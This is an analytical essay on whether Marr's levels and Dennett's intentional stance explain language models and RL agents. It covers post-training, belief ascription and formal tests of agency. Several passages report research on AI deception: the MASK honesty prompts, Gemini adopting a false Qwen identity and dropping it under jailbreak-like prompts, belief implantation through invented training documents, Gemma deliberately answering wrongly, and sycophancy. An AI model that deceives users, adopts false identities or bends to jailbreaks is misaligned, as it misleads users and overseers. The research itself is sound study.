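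The third method is to check answers against a set of axioms, as Marr checked the cash register against the rules of fair exchange. Ku and colleagues describe a study by Zhu and Griffiths that did this with GPT-4's judgements of probability. For any events A and B, coherent judgements make both of these expressions zero:

- P(A) + P(not A) − 1
- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

The chances of rain and no rain should add up to 1, so someone who puts them at 0.6 and 0.5 is incoherent. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives 0.1, whereas coherent probabilities would give zero. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 about logically related events and combined its answers in expressions that should likewise equal zero. The results departed from zero systematically, in much the same pattern as people's do. When they repeated a question, GPT-4's answers varied, and they varied most for events of middling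 probability, as people's do.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the task. GPT-4 broke the axioms, so it did badly if its task was to judge probabilities. If its task was to predict what people write, copying their incoherence may have been correct, because a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce human mistakes. The study doesn't show whether GPT-4 was copying people, since its incoherence could have other causes. Marr's "why" requires a definite task, but a model that people train for one task and use for another has at least two candidates.

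For the lower levels, Ku and colleagues suggest inferring a model's procedures from its error patterns and similarity judgements, and studying its artificial neurons directly, much as neuroscientists study brains.

### How later training changes the function

Training after pretraining adds still more tasks. Keller and Eisenmann use "instruction tuning" for training on examples of requests and suitable responses, and "reinforcement learning from human feedback" for training on people's ratings. A third kind of training produces reasoning models such as o1.

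Instruction tuning can keep the same loss and change only the training text. On the Internet, an exam question may well be followed by another exam question, but in the tuning examples it is followed by an answer. The model still predicts tokens, but its environment has changed, so a different function is now appropriate.

Reinforcement learning changes the objective from predicting text to maximising average reward. The model produces an answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward r(x, y). Suppose four-fifths of the documents that discuss some question repeat a popular mistake. An ideal predictor of those documents gives the mistake a probability of 0.8. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an ideal reward maximiser never makes the mistake. The network's outputs are now probabilities of acting in a certain way, so we can no longer read them as estimates of what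 somebody would write.

Pretraining can still leave a mark. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. With the usual form of penalty, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where P is the pretrained model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies the weight of a correct answer by about 148. A correct answer to which the pretrained model gave a probability of 0.2 then rises to 0.97, but one that started at 0.01 rises only to 0.60. The further training helps in both cases, and the answer that was improbable to begin with remains the less reliable one.

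That resembles o1's results on ciphers, but OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, and there are other possible explanations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may favour chains of reasoning that lead to probable answers, or may drift towards probable text while it writes out its reasoning, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found in earlier models.

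Later training changes both the function a model computes and the reason that function is appropriate. A pretrained model's function is appropriate because of the statistics of Internet text. After later training, part of the reason is that human raters prefer certain answers, or that certain answers pass an automatic check. The model still produces one token at a time, so "next-token predictor" correctly describes its output format, but now describes only part of its task.

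In 2023 McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis, conjecturing that next-word prediction shapes a model more because that stage of training is much longer. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation that developers applied. The results on rare ciphers support that conclusion, and suggest that the length of a training stage is a poor predictor of its influence.

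Later training may also have side effects. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models were nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but matched everyday reasoning much less well where the two diverge. For example, when a parent says "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars", most people infer that not mowing it earns nothing, which doesn't follow in formal logic. Ordinary text is full of everyday reasoning, so we wouldn't expect this weakness from next-token prediction alone. Training on problems with formally correct answers would explain it, but comparing finished models can't establish that this is the cause.

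### Does the objective explain too little?

Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the training objective constrains a language model but doesn't describe it. Kelly compares calling a model a pattern-matcher because it learned to predict tokens to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course or tributaries. Kelly thinks the computational level is already clear for language models and the missing theory is at the algorithmic level.

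Marr would have agreed that the top level leaves the algorithm open, and Kelly accepts that many of the failures McCoy and colleagues found follow directly from the objective. But I doubt that the computational level is as clear as Kelly suggests. The objective and the learned mapping are different functions, as they were for the classifier that learned to look for snow. GPT-4 and Claude 3 both began as next-token predictors, yet Claude 3 could decode some of the rare shifts that GPT-4 couldn't. The two models computed different functions on the same messages, which their shared objective can't explain.

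Some linguists argue that a system trained on the statistics of strings can't represent the structure of sentences. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call this the String Statistics Strawman in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* They reply that people learn language from sounds, and nobody infers from this that people can represent only sounds.

They also give a case in which the choice of objective seems to have mattered. To turn "the dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A network might instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "can the dog that swim will bark?" Earlier networks trained only to turn statements into questions learned a crude rule based on word order. A later study used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and its models learned the rule based on sentence structure. So an objective can influence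 which rule a network learns without specifying that rule, and researchers had to test the networks to find out which rule they had learned.

### Is "predict text" too broad?

Another possible objection is that the account fits any result, and so explains neither a model's successes nor its failures. Internet text includes chess games, proofs, computer programs and quarrels, and almost any ability would help a system predict some of it. If a model can do a task, we can say that the ability was useful for predicting text, and if it can't, that the task was too rare.

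*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) proves something similar about a theory of human reading. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of reading a word rises linearly with its surprisal, −log q, where q is the word's probability in context according to some language model. For any pattern of effort, under mild conditions, some language model makes this true. Suppose that only three words can come next, and that reading them takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. A model that gives each word a probability proportional to exp(−effort) assigns them 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, so effort always equals surprisal plus 0.59, as the theory requires. The same construction works for any three effort values.

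Cotterell's argument is about people, but it also applies to networks. Every network that outputs next-token probabilities perfectly predicts some possible body of text, namely the text it would itself produce. This is the made-to-measure utility function again, with a distribution over texts in place of a set of desires. A computational-level account therefore makes a prediction only if it specifies the body of text without relying on the network's outputs.

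Researchers long assumed that the right probabilities for human readers were those of a large corpus. If so, better models of the corpus should predict reading times better. Cotterell reports that this holds only up to a point, after which larger models predict reading times worse, and concludes that the theory needs an independent account of the reader, based for instance on the limits of human memory.

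For language models, the assumption that a corpus supplies the right probabilities is much safer, because developers trained them on one. McCoy and colleagues counted shift ciphers and variants of Pig Latin in public collections of text and compared the counts with the models' accuracy. If GPT-4 had decoded a shift of 12 as well as a shift of 13, that would have counted against their account. The public collections were only stand-ins for the companies' training data, but the differences in frequency were so large that this hardly matters. A shift of 13, for example, is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. After reinforcement learning, there is no corpus to count, so the account has to specify the rewards instead, which companies seldom publish in full.

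Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, reject the argument that probabilities from different models are interchangeable because surprisal theory is only a computational-level theory. They compared three small models on sentences that people had completed by guessing the last word. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, but the probability of a likely word grew gradually from layer to layer in Pythia and changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2.

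Cotterell replies that this objection would count against measuring any computational-level theory. That seems right about the models' different routes, which belong to the algorithmic level. But the correlation is 0.92, so the two models sometimes give different probabilities for the same word. Where they do, they already differ at the computational level, even though "it predicts the next token" is true of both.

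## Does a language model have beliefs and desires stable enough to ascribe?

People who use a chatbot say that it knows French, or that it has misunderstood the question. They rarely predict its answers by estimating the probabilities of tokens. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a programmer working with Gemini, Google's chat model. Gemini keeps assuming that the project manages its Python software with virtualenv, when it uses another tool, Poetry. The programmer decides that Gemini "thinks" the project uses virtualenv, adds a line about Poetry to the prompt and tries again.

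The programmer has followed Dennett's method. A model ought to believe what its training text and the conversation have made available to it, and nobody has yet told Gemini about Poetry. It ought to want to give helpful answers, because its developers trained it to do that. A helpful assistant that learns about Poetry will give instructions for it, so the programmer expects Gemini, once told, to do so for the rest of the conversation.

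The next-token account is compatible with this prediction but is little help in making it. After further training, a chat model produces roughly what a helpful assistant would write. The easiest way to predict its answer in a new case is to imagine an assistant that knows certain things and is trying to help. The intentional stance also predicts a pattern that isn't part of the next-token account. If Gemini now believes that the project uses Poetry, every later answer that depends on this should change, however the programmer words the questions. Ascribing beliefs to a language model is worthwhile only if patterns like this one hold.

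### The case for treating a chat model as an intentional system

Angelou (2024), in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues that Dennett's stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do. The argument has three premises:

1. Chat models behave in ways too complex for anyone to predict usefully from the design stance or the physical stance.
2. People can predict the models' behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and aims to them.
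3. Anything that people can usefully predict in this way is an intentional system.

In support of the first premise, Angelou points out that training, not a programmer, finds the solution to a task, and that knowing about a model's layers and graphics cards hardly helps someone get a useful answer from it. This is true of particular answers, but the design stance can predict some general tendencies. Chat models tend to flatter their users, which anyone who knew that developers had trained them on people's ratings could have guessed. The premise also leaves out Marr's computational level. McCoy and colleagues used GPT-4's training to predict that it would do better on common ciphers than on rare ones, without ascribing beliefs to it. So even if the design and physical stances both fail, the intentional stance isn't the only option left.

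Angelou supports the second premise by describing how people already use chatbots. A user who treats the model as a partner in conversation expects it to know what was in its training text and to aim at whatever task the user sets. Angelou also cites human-level results, such as GPT-4 passing the bar exam. But an exam result measures ability rather than predictability, since a model could pass even if nobody could predict which questions it would get wrong. One commenter on the post objected that language models still had "shocking gaps" where intentional predictions fail, such as hallucinations (invented facts stated with confidence). This objection depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether a person with the same knowledge would make them.

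The third premise is Dennett's own, and philosophers call the general view interpretationism. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the view holds that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. They argue that this doesn't exclude a system that only produces text, because much human action now takes place in text, and a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires.

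### Answers that change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to this case. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as serving one goal or expressing one belief.

Some changes in what a model seems to believe don't count against ascribing beliefs to it, because believers ought to change their minds when they get new evidence, and the prompt is most of the evidence a model has about its situation. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state which can't respond to counter-evidence isn't a belief. Language models can respond to evidence even though their weights stay fixed while people use them, because they also learn from the prompt. If someone gives a model the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then the name Marie Curie, it can work out that it should supply a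 nationality. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues, which compared GPT-2 with an ideal Bayesian reasoner on tasks of this kind. GPT-2 learned quickly, as the ideal reasoner would, and improved with more examples.

Changes in a model's apparent beliefs count against ascribing them when no evidence justifies the changes. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, a model playing chess today would have a desire to win and no interest in the poem it wrote for the same user yesterday. This preserves the ascription, but what somebody learns about the model in one conversation may not help predict its behavior in the next. If every rewording of a prompt counts as a new agent, the suggestion becomes as empty as the utility function that rewards a spam filter for whatever it does.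 The idea is informative only within a conversation, where a user can ascribe a belief from the first few answers and test it against later ones.

A model's answers may also vary because it has a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and so doesn't always say what it believes. This explanation could fit any set of answers unless we decide beforehand what would please the user. We could test it by asking the same question many times, sometimes rewording it and sometimes adding that the user hopes the answer is yes. A model that aims to please should follow the hint and ignore the rewording. If rewording alone changes its answers, the goal doesn't explain the instability.

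It is also hard to measure how strongly a model believes something. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report a 2025 argument by Keeling and Street that all three usual methods are unreliable. One method is to ask the model how confident it is, but software picks the words of the reply partly at random.

One way to test whether a model has a stable belief is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. It will answer "yes" 80 per cent of the time if T is 1, 94 per cent if T is 0.5, and 67 per cent if T is 2. A user can produce any of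 these figures without changing anything the model has learned.

The third method is to read the model's probabilities directly, but the model assigns them to tokens rather than claims. A model may name the capital of France correctly every time and still spread its probability over "Paris", "The" and "It", since each could begin a correct answer. A classifier avoids this problem because it has one output for each label.

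### Gemini as a secret agent and Gemini as Qwen

Even a consistent answer may not express what the model believes, because language models readily play characters. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind ran into this problem while looking for clear examples of deception by AI systems. To call a statement deceptive, they had to know what the model believed at the time.

One prompt in MASK, a collection of prompts for testing honesty, tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House, that there has been an incident, and that nobody else knows. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which counts as dishonest under MASK's rules. But it also described the agent's rigid posture and calm face between the lines of dialogue. A real agent would not narrate his own posture to the President,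 so "the model is writing a story" predicts this reply better than "the model is trying to deceive the President".

Smith and colleagues then took system prompts, the instructions that developers put before a conversation, from six parts of MASK and asked several Google models whether they would be likely to receive each one in real use. They asked the same about prompts that developers had written for actual applications. Every model except Gemma, a smaller open model, rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than the real prompts.

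The question itself might have made the models suspicious, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a less leading one about what job the prompt's writer most likely had. It very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for the real prompts. When they told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always dropped the character and identified itself as Gemini.

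In a second experiment, the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. This time the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the identity. Four models rated prompts of this kind far more plausible than the ones from MASK. Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. They considered whether Gemini was only following instructions, but "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same lasting effect, and neither did instructions to be a much more fanciful character.

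The contrast between the two experiments is good evidence that something like belief varies from prompt to prompt. A next-token account could still explain it after the fact, since in ordinary text people who are acting a part often step out of it, while people who give their name seldom turn out to be someone else. The belief description also predicts that Gemini should give up the false identity when it meets good evidence against it. Convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes had this effect. But so did prompts resembling jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its instructions, and the latter result fits obedience better than belief.

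Developers can also try to change a model's belief by further training. Smith and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented documents about a world where some false claim is true. The training sometimes implanted the belief, but it was more likely to fail when the claim was implausible. A rational believer would also resist an implausible claim, since it conflicts with more of what they have already read.

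### The weights, the conversation or the character?

When someone says that a language model believes something, the believer could be any of several things. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists four that the philosopher David Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy running on shared hardware, and the thread that links the steps of one conversation. Chalmers favours the thread in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A fifth candidate is the character that the model portrays.

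The choice affects which beliefs we ascribe. Applied to the two experiments with Gemini, the three most discussed candidates give different results:

| Bearer | With the secret-agent prompt | With the Qwen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No beliefs about these documents | Believes that it is Gemini, since it says so in most conversations |
| The conversation | Believes that it is writing fiction | Believes that it is Qwen |
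| The character | Believes that there has been an incident, and wants to hide it | Believes that it is Qwen |

A developer who wants to know what a model will tell most of its users should ask which beliefs can be ascribed to its weights, but someone in the middle of a conversation usually needs to know which beliefs can be ascribed to the model in that conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion users seem to meet is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only a written record connecting the steps. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, object that the character emerges in the exchange between the user and the model, as each anticipates the other, rather than inside any one copy of the model. They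 think it can therefore persist even when several models take turns to produce its words.

Keeling and Street compare a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a rambling bard. Ascribing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps us predict the game, but the players' minds explain it more simply, so we don't need to ascribe minds to the characters as well. They think a chatbot conversation has no such simpler explanation, because a description of the model's processing would not let anyone predict the conversation efficiently. They claim only that if interpretationism is true, it is plausible that chatbot characters have minds, and they don't defend interpretationism.

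Their argument works better for some characters than for others. Gemini's secret agent is like Roberta's queen, because "it is writing a story" predicts both the agent's lines and the narration around them. Ascribing beliefs to the agent then adds little to the prediction. But the everyday assistant has no obvious second set of beliefs behind it, and describing the conversation is much the same as describing the character.

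*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) raises a related problem for the view that a language model only plays roles. We can predict an actor's character without believing in the character, but that works because a real actor with intentions is performing. If a model has no mental states, something else must explain why the role is so consistent. One answer is that the model combines patterns from human writing, as players of the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse" make a picture by adding to parts they can barely see. According to the paper, this comparison fits models that have only had pretraining, which drift between voices, but is less convincing for assistants that keep a steady personality while they search the web, take in new information and cooperate with others.

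### Is the user doing the predicting?

The success of the intentional stance might depend more on the user than on the model. Another reader of Angelou's post pointed out that nobody expects a thermostat to make long-term plans just because people say it "wants" to keep the room warm. People adjust their expectations to the thing they are talking about, so in effect they have one intentional stance for thermostats and another for humans, and they have to learn a third for language models. If so, users rely heavily on their experience of chatbots to predict what a chatbot will do, and the words "belief" and "desire" contribute less than they seem to.

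A defender can reply that developers trained these models on human writing and then on human ratings, so there is good reason for human expectations to fit them. But they fit only partly, as GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers showed. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes an exercise in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending-machine business in the company's offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If a human shopkeeper had made these statements, both would have been excellent evidence of belief and intention.

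The paper concludes that a model's statements about its own mental states are weak evidence that it has those states. People often write about what they feel and intend, so a system trained on their writing will do the same whether or not its statements are true. An observer can still ascribe beliefs about poetry or the capital of France from the model's answers to many questions, without asking it about itself.

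### Sceptical and middle positions

Some philosophers reject all ascriptions of beliefs and desires to language models. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the only thing happening inside the computer is digital electronics, and that users see beliefs there because people instinctively ascribe mental states to anything that can hold a conversation. That instinct is a good reason not to treat the popularity of mental vocabulary as evidence that it is accurate. But describing the computer as electronics doesn't rule out beliefs, just as a complete description of a brain's chemistry would not show that its owner believes nothing. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses Marr to make a similar reply to the claim that a model "just" predicts the next token. A system can have correct descriptions at several levels, so a true account of its algorithm or its computational task doesn't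 exclude a psychological one.

Other sceptics object to particular steps in the argument. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, challenges Angelou's third premise by arguing that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to AI systems. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. Even if both objections are right, ascribing beliefs could still help people make predictions. Fictionalists, as Millière and Buckner's survey describes them, accept that it helps but treat the beliefs as a useful pretence.

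At the opposite extreme, according to the survey, Cappelen and Dever argue that models literally have beliefs. They think we are right to say that a chatbot answers questions, and that nothing can answer a question without the beliefs and intentions that make doing so coherent. Their argument relies heavily on everyday speech. People also say that a calculator gives the answer, but few would infer that it has intentions.

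Chalmers takes a middle position and describes the models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms let him leave open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. Dennett used "belief-analogues" for the same purpose.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* takes another middle position by distinguishing shallow mental concepts from deep ones. A deep concept applies only where a particular mechanism is present. Mental imagery is an example. People with aphantasia, who report having no mental imagery, can still solve puzzles that most people solve by rotating an object in their mind, and we say that they manage without imagery rather than that they have an unusual kind of it. Belief is shallower, because we usually ascribe it on the basis of lasting patterns in behaviour. The paper suggests that a model's belief-like states could resemble human beliefs in some respects, such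 as how they respond to evidence, and differ in others, such as how long they last. Some philosophers think instead that belief is a deep concept and requires a certain kind of internal representation, in which case talking to a model could not settle whether it has beliefs.

### Why desires are harder to ascribe than beliefs

When we explain an animal's behaviour, we usually know roughly what it wants. Smith and colleagues list feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses in most situations. If a dog runs to the kitchen, we can assume that it wants food and infer that it believes there is food there. We can usually infer a belief, a desire or an action from the other two, but with a language model we often know only one of the three. Saying that the model wants to reduce its training loss helps no more than saying that the dog wants to spread its genes.

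Several different desires can fit the same reply. In one example, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help to build a weapon and a wrong one would prevent it, and told the model to reply with only a letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It might have wanted to deceive the user, but the explanation defeated that purpose. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma "wanted" both to refuse and to obey the instruction about the letter, and compromised. They also allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to suppress the explanation.

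Actions would help show whether a language model has stable beliefs and desires, since people often reveal what they want by acting against what they say. In a conversation, however, a model's statements are its only actions. Models that use tools offer more evidence.

The desires that are easiest to identify come from outside the model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses one system prompt describing an assistant that wants to give accurate feedback rather than make someone feel good, and another describing an assistant that wants the reverse. Under each prompt, the model has to decide what to tell someone about a cake. A goal set by somebody else can still be a goal. But an employee told to be tactful keeps other aims, and people who know the employee can predict how these will limit the tact. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that a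 model's aims form a unified set of this kind, because pretraining, later training, system prompts and users' requests all influence them at once.

There is a little evidence on how stable models' preferences are. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split some money, and if the responder rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein report a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play both roles. The version based on GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously been the responder. The GPT-4 version's offers didn't change after it had been the responder, but it tended to ask for a smaller share as responder after it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein see signs of strategic skill in these results. The results also suggest that the models' preferences shift with recent experience, though a player with fixed preferences might also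 change its offers if playing the other role had taught it something about its opponent.

Some of a language model's aims are stable. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that we can predict ChatGPT's answers across many conversations by treating it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, because developers trained the model to behave that way. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin grants that many systems built on language models pursue goals, but thinks that having desires also requires using those goals in practical reasoning and acquiring a coherent set of them through learning. Most of these systems do not meet these conditions because their designers specify the goals.

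Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together, but the case for ascribing stable beliefs to a language model is stronger than the case for ascribing stable desires. If we assume that the model is trying to answer helpfully, because its developers trained it to, we can infer from its answers what it takes to be true, and check the inference by rewording the question. A belief that persists when the question is reworded is stable enough to ascribe for the length of a conversation, and one that also persists across conversations can be ascribed to the model more generally. From the desire to be helpful, we can predict that the model will try to do what the user or the system prompt asks, within the limits of its training, but we can predict very little about what it would pursue if nobody had asked it for anything.

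## When does an agent description of a network earn its place?

A network that plays video games seems to have a clearer desire than a chatbot. Its developers trained it on a score, and it plays as if it wanted a high one. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) used such a network to show how Marr's levels apply to machine learning. The network, DQN (deep Q-network), learned to play Atari games from images of the screen.

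At the computational level, DQN's goal is to produce actions that maximise reward, given what it observes. The Bellman equation expresses this mathematically. If a player always acts as well as possible afterwards, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an action scores 1 point now and leads to a state worth 10, and γ is 0.9, the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. At the algorithmic level, DQN uses Q-learning, which repeatedly moves its estimate of the left-hand side towards the right-hand side. The implementation level covers the network's architecture, the method of adjusting its weights and the store of past experience it learns from.

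Replacing "goal" with "desire" in the computational-level statement gives an intentional description of the same system, with the same actions, observations and reward. The two kinds of description are rarely closer than this.

### Why the reward is not yet a goal of the network

Hamrick and Mohamed's statement describes a learning system. DQN is a method of training networks, and the training depends on the reward because the points scored affect how the weights change. If someone freezes the weights after training and lets the network play, the reward plays no part in choosing actions. The network receives pictures and outputs a number for each possible action, and software picks the action with the highest number.

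In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Suppose someone changed the rules so that each broken brick lost points. A network still in training would gradually stop breaking bricks, but the same network with its weights frozen would carry on as before. Its outputs are estimates of future reward, so we might say it has beliefs about reward, but they are beliefs about the old rules, and losing points would not change them.

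During training, the goals "break bricks" and "score points" would have led to the same actions, so the reward could not favour one over the other, just as the wolf photographs could not favour recognising the animal over recognising the snow. "Maximise reward" therefore accurately describes the purpose of the training, but "the network wants reward" is a further claim about the trained network and may be false.

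### Agents and devices

An observer has to study a trained network itself to find out whether it has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. The observer watches a system's actions and compares explanations that treat it as a device with explanations that treat it as an agent. A device follows a rule that maps its inputs directly to outputs, while an agent has a goal and takes the best action for reaching it, apart from occasional mistakes.

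Let M_g be the probability of the observed actions according to the agent explanations, averaged over the possible goals, and let M_d be their probability according to the device explanations. If the observer starts by thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device reacted only to its last move and to whatever was in the next cell. With four moves and six kinds of cell, a device can meet 24 situations, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible rules for choosing a move in each.

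In one test, the system went straight to the magenta balloon. Its moves had a probability of about 12 in a million under the agent explanations and about 13 in a billion under the device explanations. Both numbers are tiny because any exact sequence of moves is improbable, but the first is over 900 times larger, which makes the probability that the system is an agent 99.9 per cent.

Other paths gave different verdicts:

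- A system that ran in circles came out as a device.
- So did one that followed the walls. We could say that it wanted to avoid walls, but "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its path better.
- A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still came out as an agent.
- A system that set off towards one balloon and then went to another came out as an agent only if the observer allowed agents to change their goals on the way.

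The result therefore depends on how much freedom the observer gives each description. In these tests, the agent's planner had the whole map, while the device could not detect anything past the next cell. A device with access to its position could list the right move for every square. In the general version of the method, longer descriptions get less weight, so a long list would count against the device. But a device can also be a computer program that contains a planner and a goal, and so behaves like an agent. If the observer considers all possible programs, the agent description's advantage can't be greater than the length of the planner's code.

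The agent description suits neural networks well because their mappings are so long. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. This network can play at a high level without searching ahead. Written out as a mapping, it is mostly a huge list of weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at the game of go", takes one line.

But a computational-level account also takes only one line, as it did for Dennett's chess computer. Orseau and colleagues set aside the design stance and don't explain what purpose any of their devices' rules serves. Their test can show that an agent description is better than a bare mapping, but not that it is better than a computational-level account, which covers both what is computed and why.

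### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is the best possible rock for stopping the water, so a test that looks only at what a system does might mistake it for an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to Orseau's method in *Discovering Agents*. They add that compression doesn't help when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no description of the choice is shorter than the choice itself.

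"Discovering Agents" defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

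Their main example is a mouse standing on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and moves in the chosen direction with probability p. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, this comes to 0.70, while choosing left gives 0.30. If someone changes the ice so that p is 0.25, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should choose left. If the mouse does switch, that is evidence that it was choosing right because of where that would lead.

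A further experiment can test what the mouse wants by making its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops reacting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to reinforcement learning, and their answer matches the Breakout example. The training process is an agent, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but the frozen policy in general is not. Dennett's thermostat is not an agent either, because an existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process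 that creates them.

They say "in general" because a frozen network may sometimes pass. If its training covered many versions of the world and its inputs reveal which version it is in, it can adapt without changing its weights. A language model may do this when a user says that "left" now moves a piece to the right. We could call this a new policy, or the old policy with a new input. *Discovering Agents* requires the modeller to settle such questions in advance by labelling some variables as mechanisms, the rules that govern how other variables behave. The same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on these labels, an objection raised in a later critique described below.

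An agent description also depends on where we draw the system's boundaries. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a part called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and a part called the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents here. The critic's goal is to make accurate estimates, and the actor's is to get a high rating from the critic, so neither has reward itself as its goal. When the same system is modelled in less detail, the method finds a single agent that pursues reward.

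*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) extends this definition from single networks to systems of people and several AI agents, under the name "functional agency".

Of the formal tests, Kenton's definition comes closest to comparing an agent description with a full account of what a network computes and why. Under this definition, an agent computes a function that suits its task and would change that function if its actions had different effects. The frozen Breakout player computes a suitable function but would not change it, so calling the network an agent would wrongly lead us to expect it to adjust.

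### How well does a goal predict the actions?

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no, but Dennett thought that believers came in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead, and theirs is the critique about labelling. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues some utility function U than by guessing at random. For one decision among n options, it is

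max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)], where π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β U(a, s)).

The policy π_β belongs to an imagined agent that pursues U with reliability β. The agent acts at random if β is zero and always takes the best action if β is infinite. The observer uses whichever β best predicts the real system, so a system that pursues U imperfectly can still get a positive score.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives the two actions weights of 2 and ½, so the imagined mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Predicting the real mouse's actions this way gives an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69,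 and so would one that always avoided it, because U predicts that mouse just as well with a negative β.

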